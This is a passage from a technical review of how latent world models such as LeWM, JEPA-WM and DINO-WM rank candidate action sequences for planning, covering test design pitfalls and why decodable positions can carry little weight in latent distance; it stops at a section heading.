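Adding candidates doesn't make up for having too few starts and goals, because a model may rank well from one start and badly from another. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, the correlation typically had a standard deviation of about 0.2 across cases, so an average over its 30 cases has a standard error of about 0.04. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* accounts for this variation by resampling whole episodes, each with all its candidates, when it calculates confidence intervals.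 Duplicates can also inflate the number of cases. In Zhang and Li's Meta-World test, 200 of the 750 cases duplicated earlier ones, leaving 550 distinct cases.

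## How well do current models rank successful sequences above altered ones?

On Push-T, LeWM usually gives an expert's recorded actions a better planning score than any of 31 alternatives. Zhang and Li ran this test on 500 cases, each with a start frame and a later goal frame from the same expert demonstration. They counted how often the recorded actions had the best score, including ties:

| Model | Expert sequence ranked first | Chance |
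|---|---|---|
| LeWM, released version | 69.6% | 5.3% |
| LeWM, retrained for 50 epochs | 85.0% | 5.8% |
| Delta-JEPA, trained for 50 epochs | 52.8% | 4.8% |

Delta-JEPA did worst here, although its training method should help a planner tell actions apart. It is a variant of LeWM in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced SIGReg with a network that has to recover the action from the difference between two latents. The network can't do this if the encoder ignores the effects of actions.

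With 500 cases, the sampling error is about two percentage points, so these three models do differ. But the results don't show which training method is better, because Zhang and Li trained the last two models only once each, though with the same data and nearly the same settings, and the two versions of LeWM differ by 15 points. *Delta-JEPA* reports the opposite order in its planning tests, which used other trained versions and where Delta-JEPA solved 89.1% of Push-T episodes and LeWM 84.5%.

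Probe results from the same paper suggest a possible but untested reason for Delta-JEPA's low ranking score. A linear probe recovered the pusher's location slightly better from Delta-JEPA than from LeWM (r of 0.998 versus 0.991), but the block's location less well (0.929 versus 0.979). Delta-JEPA's training may give the pusher more weight in the latent because the pusher's movement reveals the action. An altered sequence that brings the pusher to the right place could then outrank the expert sequence even if the block ends up elsewhere.

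The percentages also depend on how the 31 alternatives were made, which Zhang and Li don't specify. Random sequences are easy to reject. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, report a median planning score of 0.13 for the recorded actions in 21 Push-T trajectories and 1.93 for random ones. When they replaced each block of five recorded actions with its average, the altered sequences still reached the goal in all 21 trajectories. Their median score was also 0.13, so the model's equal score was correct.

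Small alterations chosen to exploit the model's errors are much harder to rank correctly. In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched near the recorded actions for versions whose predicted latent was closer to the recorded outcome, and found them in four environments. When executed from the same simulator state, these versions ended farther from the recorded outcome than the recorded actions did. An expert sequence can therefore rank first among 32 candidates even though a worse sequence nearby has a lower, and so better, score. CEM, which searches for low scores, may find that worse sequence.

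### LeWM's ranking of random candidates

A model can recognise the expert sequence without ranking the other candidates correctly. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* tested the full ranking of 64 random candidates for each of 30 start-goal pairs. The average Spearman correlation between LeWM's ranking and the ranking by true cost was 0.280 on Push-T, 0.504 on Reacher and 0.549 on TwoRoom. Adding a loss that trains the model to recover actions from pairs of latents raised the Push-T figure to 0.420.

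LeWM did even worse in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026), which also executed 64 random candidates in each of 30 scenes. On the easier version of the paper's task, LeWM's correlation was −0.02. Adding action-recovery training raised it to 0.84. The correlation was 0.88 when this training was applied only to the encoder and 0.03 when it was applied only to the predictor. Shuffling the actions removed the benefit, so the improvement came from information about the actions rather than from the extra training.

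On the harder version, the candidate sequences typically moved the object by only 2.6 pixels. The correlation fell to 0.12 even for the improved model, probably because the outcomes differed so little.

### Executed candidates for JEPA-WM and DINO-WM

Zhang and Li's main test used the released JEPA-WM and DINO-WM models without retraining them. For each of 144 episodes per task, they executed four sets of 64 candidates, each 30 actions long. Two sets came from the last and first rounds of a small CEM search with five rounds. The third contained recorded actions from similar start states, and the fourth contained simple movements that ignore the goal, such as constant, random and oscillating actions. The table gives the normalised regret, where 0 is the best pick and 1 a random one:

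| Candidates | Model | PointMaze | Push-T | Wall | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last CEM round | JEPA-WM | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Last CEM round | DINO-WM | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.50 | not tested |
| First CEM round | JEPA-WM | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| First CEM round | DINO-WM | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.49 | not tested |
| Recorded actions | JEPA-WM | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 1.99 |
| Recorded actions | DINO-WM | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.09 | not tested |
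| Simple movements | JEPA-WM | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Simple movements | DINO-WM | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.18 | not tested |

On PointMaze, Push-T and Wall, both models beat a random choice with every set, and no 95% confidence interval includes 1. Sequences from Push-T, where the agent has to move an object, are no harder to rank than those from PointMaze by this measure.

Regret is highest for the last CEM round, where the candidates resemble one another and have similar scores. In one PointMaze search, the top-ranked candidate scored 0.614 (lower is better) and missed the goal, while another scored 0.627 and reached it. JEPA-WM's last round contained a successful candidate in 130 of the 144 PointMaze episodes, and the top-ranked candidate succeeded in 81 of those 130 (62%). A random pick would have succeeded in 38%. On Push-T, the top-ranked candidate succeeded in 68% and a random pick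 would have succeeded in 7%, but only 38 episodes had a successful candidate.

The last round's candidates are harder to rank, so regret is higher, but they are also better than the first round's. On Push-T, JEPA-WM's top-scored candidate succeeded in 18.1% of all episodes when it came from the last round and in 2.8% when it came from the first.

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a maze with a simulated four-legged robot. In each of 300 states, they executed eight recorded action sequences and eight that a planner had already optimised against the model's own score. The model picked the best recorded sequence in 27.0% of cases and the best optimised one in 12.0%, where chance is 12.5%. The Spearman correlation fell from 0.41 for recorded sequences to −0.03 for optimised ones. Yet the top-scored optimised sequence ended closer to the goal on average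 than the top-scored recorded one, with errors of 24.3 and 30.1. Liu and colleagues measured true cost as the latent distance between the real final image and the goal, so their result tests the predictor but not whether latent distance matches physical distance.

Meta-World is the exception in Zhang and Li's table. On candidates from the last CEM round, JEPA-WM can't be distinguished from a random choice. None of those candidates reached the goal, so this result only shows how the model orders failures. With recorded actions, the model does much worse than chance. In the 38 episodes with a successful candidate, it never ranked one first. Most of this failure remains when the score uses the real final image (a regret of 1.75), so the predictor isn't the main cause.

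### Scripted and perturbed candidates

A separate test by Zhang and Li used the same JEPA-WM models with candidates fixed in advance. For PointMaze and Wall, each case had 12 recorded sequences of ten actions. For Push-T, it had 32 sequences from 16 scripted ways of pushing the block. For Meta-World, it had the expert sequence, altered versions of it and simple movements. Dividing the reported regret by that of a random choice gives values comparable to those in the previous table:

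| Task | Cases | Hit@1 | Hit@1 by chance | Normalised regret | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 256 | 31.6% | 8.3% | 0.30 | 0.581 |
| Wall | 256 | 50.8% | 9.6% | 0.18 | 0.623 |
| Push-T | 618 | 2.43% | 5.8% | 1.07 | 0.065 |
| Meta-World | 750 | 0.0% | 6.0% | 1.10 | −0.597 |

Results on the two navigation tasks agree fairly well with the main test. On PointMaze, the regret is almost the same as for recorded actions (0.31), although these candidates are shorter and fewer.

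On Push-T, the model ranked the best candidate first in 15 cases, compared with 36 expected from a random ranking. Counting repeated cases only once narrows the gap (3.1% compared with 5.9%), but it is still unlikely to be due to chance. The overall quality of the model's picks, measured by regret, can't be distinguished from that of random choices.

On Meta-World, the model's top-scored candidate held the gripper still in 491 of the 750 cases and moved at random in another 254. The best candidate was usually full-speed movement in the +y direction and otherwise nearly always the expert sequence, with or without added noise, but the model never ranked either first. The correlation is strongly negative because the model consistently scored some kinds of movement above others. It doesn't mean that the model reverses the order of similar candidates.

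This result is hard to reconcile with the regret of 0.25 for simple movements in the main test, since that set also included standing still and full-speed movement along +y. Part of the difference may come from how the two tests defined the true cost. The main test used only the gripper's distance from the goal, while the scripted test compared the simulator's whole state vector with the state at the end of an expert run.

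DINO-WM's scripted results come from only 32 cases per task. On PointMaze, its Hit@1 of 21.9% can't be distinguished from JEPA-WM's 28.1% on the same cases. On Wall, DINO-WM reached 71.9% and JEPA-WM 40.6%, and DINO-WM got right every case that JEPA-WM did. Yet in the main test, JEPA-WM had lower regret than DINO-WM on Wall with three of the four candidate sets. Which model does better on a task can therefore depend on the candidates and the measure.

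### Changing the image encoder

Zhang and Li also tested whether a different pretrained encoder would improve the ranking on the two manipulation tasks. They trained the same kind of predictor on DINOv2 and on four video encoders from the V-JEPA family. On Push-T, all five models had higher regret than a random ranking. On Meta-World, four of the five did, including those built on V-JEPA 2. That encoder had the smallest position errors in the Meta-World probes of Alrasheed and colleagues.

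V-JEPA 1 was the exception on Meta-World. Its top-scored candidate was to do nothing in 743 of 750 cases, and it never ranked the best candidate first. Doing nothing happened to be better than the average candidate under this test's true cost, so the low regret is not evidence of a good ranking. Zhang and Li trained each model once with one set of settings, so the comparison is weak evidence about the encoders in general. It does show that the poor results on these candidates aren't limited to the released JEPA-WM model.

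### Why the Push-T results disagree

The same JEPA-WM model clearly beats chance in the main Push-T test and fails to do so in the scripted one. The choice of measure isn't the reason, because its normalised regret is between 0.27 and 0.58 in the first test and 1.07 in the second. But the tests differ in several other ways:

| | Main test | Scripted test |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | CEM samples, recorded actions and simple movements | 16 scripted ways of pushing, two versions of each |
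| Goal | A later state from the same recording | The block at a fixed target pose |
| True cost | Position error of pusher and block, or angle error, whichever is larger relative to its limit | How much of the target the block leaves uncovered |
| Moment judged | Last step | Best step |
| Simulator | The version released with JEPA-WM | A separate implementation |

The pusher may explain much of the disagreement between the main and scripted tests. The true cost includes the pusher's position in the main test but not in the scripted one. The planning score depends on that position in both tests, through the image and proprioception. A model that predicted the pusher well and the block badly could therefore beat chance in the main test and fail in the scripted one.

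The choice of candidate sequences could have a similar effect. Random and recorded sequences often take the pusher to very different places, which makes them easier to tell apart. The scripted sequences are all meant to push the block, so their ranking may depend more on the details of contact. Also, 2.6% of their action values lay outside the range in the model's training data.

Hit@1 was still 3.9%, below the 5.9% expected by chance, when the true cost also came from the last step, so the choice of step can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and Li note that their results can't separate the effect of the candidates from that of the true cost. Applying both costs to the same executed candidates would separate the two effects.

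The navigation candidates were recorded and the manipulation candidates were scripted, so any difference in ranking results could come from the task or from the kind of candidate. The scripted test therefore doesn't show that manipulation is harder to rank than navigation.

### A fluid-control model without goal images

A model can rank slightly altered sequences well under more favourable conditions. *Learning Control-Oriented World Models for Fluid–Solid Interaction* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents FSI-WM, a world model trained for tasks in which water moves solid objects. In three tasks, a nozzle uses a water jet to balance two balls, carry one ball to a series of goals, or move two balls around a circle. In the fourth, a simulated eel swims along a path.

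FSI-WM takes positions, velocities and a compact description of the flow as input, rather than camera images. It predicts how these change, and a formula computes the task reward from the predicted positions and velocities, so the score doesn't depend on a goal image or a latent distance.

The ranking test started from 32 states for each task. The candidates were the action sequence chosen by the trained controller and 15 versions of it, each shifted by 0.2 in a fixed direction, with actions ranging from −1 to 1. The researchers executed all 16 from the same simulator snapshot and scored the predicted and real outcomes with the same function. These are the average Spearman correlations between the two rankings:

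| Balancing | Transport | Circular orbit | Eel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

These correlations are far above chance, since random scores would give an average within about 0.1 of zero. They are also well above LeWM's 0.28 on Push-T, even though the candidates here are close variations of one sequence. But FSI-WM had an easier problem in other respects. It was trained on the controller's own experience and tested on states that the same controller reached. The jet-task sequences also lasted only 16 steps, or about 0.06 seconds. Over that time, the typical error in the predicted coordinates of a ball with a 50 mm radius stayed at or below 6.2 mm.

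Because the same function scores both outcomes, only prediction errors can change the order. In LeWM or JEPA-WM, even perfect predictions can produce the wrong order if latent distance doesn't match the true distance to the goal. The fluid result is therefore good evidence that a learned predictor can distinguish the effects of similar actions, but it doesn't test whether distance to a goal image is a good planning score.

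## When does a ranking score mislead?

A model's ranking result depends on which alternative action sequences the test includes, how far away the goal is, and which predicted step the planning score uses. Changing these choices can take the same model from nearly perfect to no better than chance.

### Alternatives that are too easy

*IMWM* reports a test in which demonstrated actions nearly always ranked near the top. For each task, the researchers used 100 start–goal pairs and ranked each demonstrated sequence among 256 noisy alternatives. To make these, they took another demonstration with a similar start and goal and added smoothly varying noise to its actions. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the noise CEM uses at the start of its search.

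| Task | Demonstration ranked first of 257 | In the top 5 | In the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGBench-Cube | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| TwoRoom | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Push-T | 84% | 97% | 100% |

A random ranking would put the demonstration first in only 0.4% of cases. But with noise this large, probably few of the alternatives end near the goal, so the test mainly shows that the planning score can reject poor sequences.

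The planning score in this test was also unusual because it combined latent distance with the output of a second network that had learned to give demonstrated actions good scores. The combined score could therefore favour the demonstration without predicting where its actions lead. But latent distance alone also ranked the demonstration highly. Its mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the demonstration's rank, was 0.918 on Cube and 0.856 on Push-T, where a random order would give 0.024. The Push-T figure implies that the demonstration came first in at least 71% of cases.

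When a search in *IMWM* found at least one successful candidate, latent distance nearly always ranked a successful one first. This is less impressive than it looks, for a similar reason. About 93% to 95% of all the candidates in those searches succeeded, so a random pick would have done almost as well.

Random alternatives can also hide differences between models. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, the researchers compared five encoders using 20-step rollouts and a target 20 steps away, so the expert sequence ended at the target. Every encoder got an almost perfect expert percentile against random sequences. Clear differences appeared when the alternatives were copies of the expert's actions with noise of size 0.25:

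| Encoder | Expert percentile, random alternatives | Expert percentile, perturbed expert |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.00 | 13.02 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.00 | 20.70 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 0.02 | 28.90 |
| DINOv2 | 0.00 | 33.73 |
| VideoPrism | 0.34 | 35.43 |

The order of the encoders also changed. DINOv2 was the best of the five in a test with random alternatives and five-step rollouts, but fourth against the perturbed sequences. Because the rollout length also differed, we can't attribute the change to the alternatives alone.

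A ranking score can also mislead when the alternatives are too close to the expert's actions. For V-JEPA 2.1, the average percentile rose from 2.5 to 12.3 and then to 25.0 as the noise shrank from 0.5 to 0.25 and 0.1. But a copy with very little noise may end almost where the expert does, so choosing it would barely worsen the planner's result. Results for several noise sizes are more informative than results for one, especially if the researchers also execute the alternatives and report how much worse they are.

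### Candidates that are nearly alike

A planner's candidate action sequences become more alike as the search proceeds. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* reports the Spearman correlation between planning scores and true costs at three points in a 30-round search. The Push-T figures are averages over 15 cases. The paper's own model, DA-LeWM, is trained on action recovery and also to output the demonstrated action from the current latent and the goal's latent.

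| Model and task | First round | Middle round | Elites of the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, Push-T | 0.403 | 0.227 | 0.036 |
| LeWM with action recovery, Push-T | 0.523 | 0.261 | −0.089 |
| DA-LeWM, Push-T | 0.536 | 0.253 | −0.011 |
| DA-LeWM with reward and value targets, Push-T | 0.515 | 0.249 | −0.010 |
| LeWM without SIGReg, Push-T | 0.029 | −0.017 | −0.102 |
| LeWM, Reacher | 0.468 | 0.446 | 0.220 |

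On Push-T, the correlation among the elites is near zero for every variant. With 30 elites in each of 15 cases, random scores would typically give an average correlation within about 0.1 of zero. A comparison based on random candidates can therefore show a clear advantage for one model that disappears by the end of the search. The decline varies by task, and on Reacher LeWM still ranks the elites somewhat better than chance. These models trained for only one pass through the data, so longer training might change the figures.

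The paper explains the decline with a condition on how far apart two true costs have to be. Let J be a candidate's true cost and D the distance between its predicted final latent and the goal's latent. Suppose that the encoder multiplies true distances by a factor between k₁ and k₂, and that the predicted latent is wrong by at most ε. Then

k₁J − ε ≤ D ≤ k₂J + ε

Candidate A is certain to rank ahead of candidate B if k₁J_B > k₂J_A + 2ε. With k₁ = 1, k₂ = 2 and ε = 1, a candidate with a true cost of 2 is certain to outrank only those with a cost above 6. Random candidates often differ by that much, but fewer do once the search concentrates on similar sequences. Pairs that don't meet the condition may still be in the right order, but this isn't guaranteed.

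The correlation between planning score and true cost can be low among the elites even if the score is as accurate as before. Suppose the score equals the true cost plus random error of a fixed size, and the two have a correlation of 0.40 across all candidates. If the spread of true costs shrinks to a quarter, the correlation falls to about 0.11, although the errors are no larger. Selecting elites by their scores lowers the correlation further, because a candidate can score well either by ending near the goal or because the model underestimates its cost, and the score alone doesn't show which.

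The order of the elites may also matter little to CEM, which executes their average. The order matters more if some of the similar candidates succeed and others fail, as in Zhang and Li's small PointMaze searches. Researchers can make the correlation interpretable by reporting the spread of true costs and the share of successful candidates at each stage, since a correlation near zero is harmless if nearly all the elites succeed.

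On Push-T, the average correlation also depended on the choice of cases. LeWM's correlation for random candidates was 0.403 in the search test, 0.280 in the paper's main test with 30 cases and 0.338 in a third test with 20. A difference of 0.1 between models from separate tests is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The comparison between LeWM and the variants with extra action targets is more reliable because all of them were tested on the same cases, and each variant's improvement in the first round was statistically significant.

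### Nothing to rank

A ranking score can mislead when a test's candidates barely differ in true cost. On OGBench-Cube, random action sequences often miss the cube, so all or nearly all the candidates in a set can have the same true cost. The start–goal pairs may contribute. In the comparison reported in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, random actions solved 48% of Cube episodes, probably because the cube had often barely moved between the recorded start and goal frames. When the cube has barely moved, a candidate that never touches it is as good as any other.

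A similar problem explains a result in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, where LeWM with action-recovery training had a correlation of 0.84 on the easier task but only 0.12 on the harder one. The paper's simulated scenes, called SLIM, contain a small pusher, several small objects and coloured zones. On the easier task, only the pusher has to reach a zone, and the true costs of the random candidates spread over 145 pixels.

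At the medium level, the pusher has to move an object into a zone. The candidate action sequences moved the object by a median of only 2.6 pixels, while the success test allows an error of 40 pixels. When the researchers varied the objects' mass and damping, the pusher still didn't touch any object within 25 steps in 24 to 28 of 32 random starts. The correlation of 0.12 is therefore very weak evidence of how well the model ranks pushes.

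The planning results suggest that the model can sometimes choose a useful push. At the hard level, where the pusher has to steer the object, the planner succeeded in 16% of trials. Moving in one fixed direction for a set number of steps never succeeded there, even with the best direction and duration chosen afterwards. The medium-level results are weaker evidence, because the planner succeeded in 24% of trials and the fixed movement in 20%.

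The same paper reports a case in which the model with the better ranking result planned worse. LeWM's ranking correlation was 0.88 when action-recovery training applied only to the encoder and 0.84 when it applied to both the encoder and the predictor. Yet the encoder-only version succeeded in 29.0% of planning trials, compared with 36.8% for the full version. Averaged over three training runs of each version, the difference was about 5 percentage points.

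The paper suggests that training the predictor may make the ranking slightly less accurate but produce rollouts that CEM can use better over a whole episode. A simpler explanation is that the two results come from different tasks. The correlations were measured on the easy level, where there is nothing to push, while the planning advantage came from the medium and hard levels. Ranking candidate action sequences that push the object would test this.

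Before interpreting a correlation, researchers can check whether the true costs vary enough by counting the distinct values and comparing their spread with the success limit. If the spread is too small, recorded pushes or samples from later search rounds may give more varied outcomes than random actions. Reporting how many cases had too little variation also shows how much of the task the remaining results cover.

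### A goal beyond the imagined rollout

Planners often simulate fewer steps than a task requires, because longer rollouts need more computation and accumulate more error. The planning score then compares a predicted latent with a goal that no candidate action sequence could reach within those steps.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* measures how far a goal can be before the ranking becomes unreliable. It defines the plannable range as the largest tested distance at which the average expert percentile is at most 10. With rollouts of five control steps, each with two actions, the range was five to ten steps for all five encoders. The expert needed 16 to 53 steps to complete the tasks.

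The exact range depends on the threshold and on the distances tested, which were 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 steps. With a threshold of 20 instead of 10, DINOv2's range would be 20 steps instead of 10. But the effect of rollout length is clear in the results for V-JEPA 2.1 on four tasks with doors and drawers. These are expert percentiles against random alternatives:

| Length of the rollout | Target 5 steps ahead | Target 10 steps ahead | Target 20 steps ahead |
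|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.51 | 5.16 | 32.90 |
| 10 steps | 0.45 | 0.00 | 15.71 |
| 20 steps | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

One reason for the decline is that all the candidates get similar scores when the target is distant, so a small prediction error can change their order. On one task, the best random candidate scored 40% below the average when the target was five steps away, but only 3% below it at 20 steps.

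A ranking score can also mislead when the right actions don't bring the scene closer to the goal at first, as when the gripper must move into position before it can grasp something. In a drawer-closing task with a target 20 steps away, the expert's percentile was 75 with a five-step rollout, which is worse than chance, and 0 with a 20-step rollout.

A test in *IMWM* shows the same effect with LeWM. The researchers kept the candidates and goal fixed and calculated the latent distance after each of the five predicted action blocks. On Push-T, the demonstration's mean reciprocal rank was 0.010 after one block, below the 0.024 expected by chance. It was 0.106 after three blocks and 0.856 after all five.

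A ranking score can mislead even when the predictions behind it are accurate. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, a predictor with 81 times as many parameters had lower prediction errors but the same plannable range. The paper also replaced the model with the simulator, which predicts every outcome exactly, and scored candidates by the true distance between the predicted and target states. The planner still simulated only five steps ahead and replanned after each step. Its success rate on 16 Meta-World tasks was 92% with targets five steps ahead and 41% with targets 20 steps ahead. The learned model reached 40% with the more distant targets, so a poor ranking for a distant goal isn't in itself evidence of a poor model.

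Extending the rollout until it reaches the goal helps less than the table's perfect percentile of 0.00 suggests, because random alternatives also become easier to reject over 20 steps. Random movements partly cancel out, while the expert's movements add up. Against expert sequences perturbed with noise of 0.25, the percentile at 20 steps was 12.25, which misses the paper's threshold. At 30 steps it was 6.54, but that average leaves out one of the four tasks.

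Longer rollouts did improve planning. With a picture of the completed task as the goal, success on the 16 tasks rose from 30% with five-step rollouts to 47% with 30-step rollouts, even though the planner tried fewer candidates to keep computation the same. With the full number of candidates, success with 30-step rollouts reached 52%. Intermediate targets five steps ahead raised success to 76% with only five-step rollouts, but those targets came from an expert's solution to the same episode, which a planner wouldn't normally have.

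### Scoring a step that the agent never executes

Many planners imagine a long action sequence but execute only its first part before planning again. Vesessook and Yang point out in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that a score for the last imagined step is then based on a moment the agent never reaches under that plan.

Suppose the goal is one block of actions away and the planner predicts five blocks ahead. One candidate moves to the goal immediately and waits there. Another waits for four blocks and moves during the fifth. Both have the same predicted end state, so they get the same planning score. If the agent executes only the first block before replanning, and the planner chooses the second candidate every time, the agent never moves. A test that executes all five blocks would count either choice as correct.

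Vesessook and Yang found that, for models like LeWM, scoring the end of the executed part of the plan restored planning performance on Push-T and TwoRoom. They also found that summing costs along the rollout helped substantially across a wider set of standard tasks. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* reports a similar result on a version of SLIM with larger objects, where the agent replanned after every block. Averaging the distance over all predicted steps gave a success rate of 33.5%, compared with 8.3% for scoring only the last step.

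Averaging over the steps doesn't fully solve the problem. The same paper used it on Push-T with plans twice as long as those in training. LeWM with action-recovery training succeeded in 83% of episodes when the agent executed each plan in full, but in only 20% when it replanned after every block. The value of a ranking therefore depends on how the planner uses it. Vesessook and Yang recommend reporting both the replanning interval and the step that the planner scores.

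Scoring only the executed part of the rollout also has a drawback, because the goal may again lie beyond this shorter part. In a version of TwoRoom where the agent has to use a distant door, planning with the best latent score that Vesessook and Yang tried succeeded only 26.5% of the time. A planner with intermediate waypoints succeeded between 78.8% and 92.7% of the time.

### Rankings that don't depend on the goal

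A model can rank candidate action sequences better than chance without using the goal. If some candidates drive the agent into a far corner, they end far from almost any goal, so the model can rank them low regardless of the goal image.

Zhang and Li tested for this by swapping goals. They encoded the real image at the end of each candidate and ranked the candidates by latent distance to the goal of the previous episode. The true costs still referred to the original goal. If the ranking depends entirely on the goal, the swap should raise normalised regret to about 1, the level of a random pick. These are the results for candidates from the last CEM round:

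| Task | Model | Regret with the right goal | Regret with the swapped goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | JEPA-WM | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0.08 | 1.33 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 0.51 | 1.12 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 0.42 | 1.01 |
| Meta-World | JEPA-WM | 0.83 | 0.91 |

On PointMaze, Push-T and Wall, the ranking of these candidates clearly depends on the goal. The regret can exceed 1 because the search has already concentrated the candidates around the right goal, so the candidate nearest to another goal may be unusually bad.

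With the other candidate sets, regret under the swapped goal was only 0.38 to 0.87. A regret of 0.38 means that ranking with the wrong goal still achieves 62% of the possible improvement over a random pick. Some of the low regrets that Zhang and Li found for first-round samples, recorded actions and simple movements therefore don't show that the model can identify the candidate that leads to the requested goal.

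On Meta-World, swapping the goal only raised the regret from 0.83 to 0.91. The ranking was already poor with the right goal, so it had little accuracy to lose. The change can also be small if the two goals are close together, which researchers can avoid by choosing swapped goals far from the original.

Reporting the regret under both goals shows how much the goal contributes to a ranking. The extra test takes little work because a candidate's final state doesn't depend on the goal. Researchers can execute a set of candidates once, calculate their true costs for several goals, and check whether the model's first choice changes with the goal as it should.

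## Why can a model encode positions well and still rank actions badly?

A probe learns a separate weight for each number in the latent, so it can amplify a weak signal. The planning score adds up the squared differences, weighting every number equally. A position can therefore be easy to decode and still have almost no effect on which action sequence the planner chooses.

Suppose a latent consists of two numbers, (0.1·x, n). Here x is the object's position error in centimetres, and n is something irrelevant to the task, such as the lighting. The goal's latent is (0, 0). Two candidates end as follows:

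| Candidate | x | n | Contribution of x | Contribution of n | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 cm | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| B | 5 cm | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

The planner picks B, which leaves the object five times as far from the goal. It does so even though the example assumes perfect predictions and a linear probe can recover x exactly by multiplying the first number by 10.

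In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) define the metric leverage of a latent direction as its average contribution to the squared distance between two latents. If the two latents are unrelated, this equals twice the variance along that direction. They prove that a linear probe can decode the state perfectly even when the correlation between latent distances and state distances is arbitrarily close to zero. In the example, if x and n are independent Gaussian variables with the same spread, the correlation between the squared distances is about 0.01.

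### Position directions in TwoRoom

*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* found this mismatch in three trained versions of LeWM. A linear probe recovered the agent's position in TwoRoom with an R² of 0.998 and a typical error of 1.8 pixels. The researchers then ran the planner on 40 cases, half with the goal in the agent's room and half with it across the wall. When the planner scored action sequences by the usual latent distance, the agent reached the goal in 1.7% of trials.

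Next, they kept the model and the search and changed only the planning score. The planner now used the probe to decode each predicted final position and scored that position by its distance from the goal. Success rose to 94.2%, so the predictions were accurate enough for the task.

To measure how much the position contributes to latent distance, write the probe as Wz + b, where W has one row for each coordinate. Let δ = ẑ_H − z_g be the difference between the predicted final latent and the goal's latent. The projection

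P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W

keeps the part of δ that lies along the two directions the probe uses. The remaining part is perpendicular to it, so the squared distance splits exactly:

‖δ‖² = ‖Pδ‖² + ‖(I − P)δ‖²

The first term supplied only 0.5% to 0.7% of the total. If all 192 directions contributed equally, two of them would supply 1.04%. The planner did very differently depending on which part it scored:

| Planning score | Success |
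|---|---|
| Whole latent distance | 1.7% |
| Position directions only | 90.8% |
| All other directions | 1.7% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 94.2% |

For one version of LeWM, latent distance also ranked action sequences much worse than decoded positions did. The researchers scored 300 random candidates in each of 100 cases with distant goals, then compared the scores with the true length of the shortest route left to the goal. The average Spearman correlation was 0.018 for latent distance and 0.860 for decoded positions. A larger search with latent distance didn't help. Success on the 40 cases was still only 2.5% with 1,000 candidates per round and twice as many rounds.

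Overlap between the probe's training data and the test cases doesn't explain the improvement. The researchers refitted the probe without any recording that supplied a start or goal, and scoring with the position directions alone still succeeded in 89.2% of trials.

The 1.7% figure comes from deliberately difficult cases, in which the same-room goals were as far away as those across the wall. On a set without this restriction, ranking actions by latent distance succeeded 55% of the time. Seven other versions of LeWM reached 82% to 96% of goals 25 steps ahead. The distance to the goal seems to matter more than the wall, because one version reached only 5% of the same-room goals in the difficult set.

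### A score learned from time gaps

Decoding positions requires labels from the simulator. The same study therefore trained a replacement score, the trajectory reachability model (TRM), on recordings without position labels. It is a small network m that estimates how many steps separate two frames of the same recording. Its inputs are the two latents, their difference and the absolute value of that difference, and its training target is

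y_ij = |t_i − t_j|

The encoder and predictor stay frozen, and the planner scores each candidate action sequence by m(ẑ_H, z_g). Time gaps are useful here because a recorded agent can't pass through the wall. The time gap between two frames had a Spearman correlation of 0.883 with the length of the shortest route.

On the 100 cases with distant goals, TRM raised LeWM's success from 7.0% to 96.7%, even though its training data excluded every recording that supplied a start or goal. PLDM's success rose from 32.7% to 84.0%. Shuffling the time gaps among the training pairs reduced both models' success to 0%. TRM also raised the ranking's Spearman correlation from 0.018 to 0.729 in one version of LeWM.

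The training pairs have to include long gaps. On the 40 difficult cases, TRM succeeded 97.5% of the time when its pairs spanned whole episodes and 36.7% when no gap exceeded 50 steps. The recordings also have to include states near doors. A version trained on true route lengths succeeded in every case when half of its training states were near a door, and in none when all of them were far from one. This version also transferred poorly to other layouts, succeeding 70% and 44% of the time with the door in two new positions and 0% with the wall rotated.

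Results outside navigation are mixed. On Reacher, TRM raised success from 88.7% to 94.0% in one comparison, but success dropped to 79.0% in a separate test of TRM alone. On Push-T, a similar network trained on true state distances raised success from 40.0% to 52.7% for goals 50 steps ahead when its output was added to the latent distance. It didn't help for goals 25 steps ahead, where latent distance already achieved 88.0%.

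Zhang and Li built their own version of the reachability score for PointMaze. It halved the regret on a fixed set of candidates, but when they used it to choose among the planner's own candidates, success fell from 33 to 28 of 48 episodes. One reason may be that their true cost in this test included velocity, whereas success depends only on position. In most of the episodes lost with the new score, the chosen candidate was closer to the goal when velocity counted, but no closer in position.

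### Why position gets so little weight

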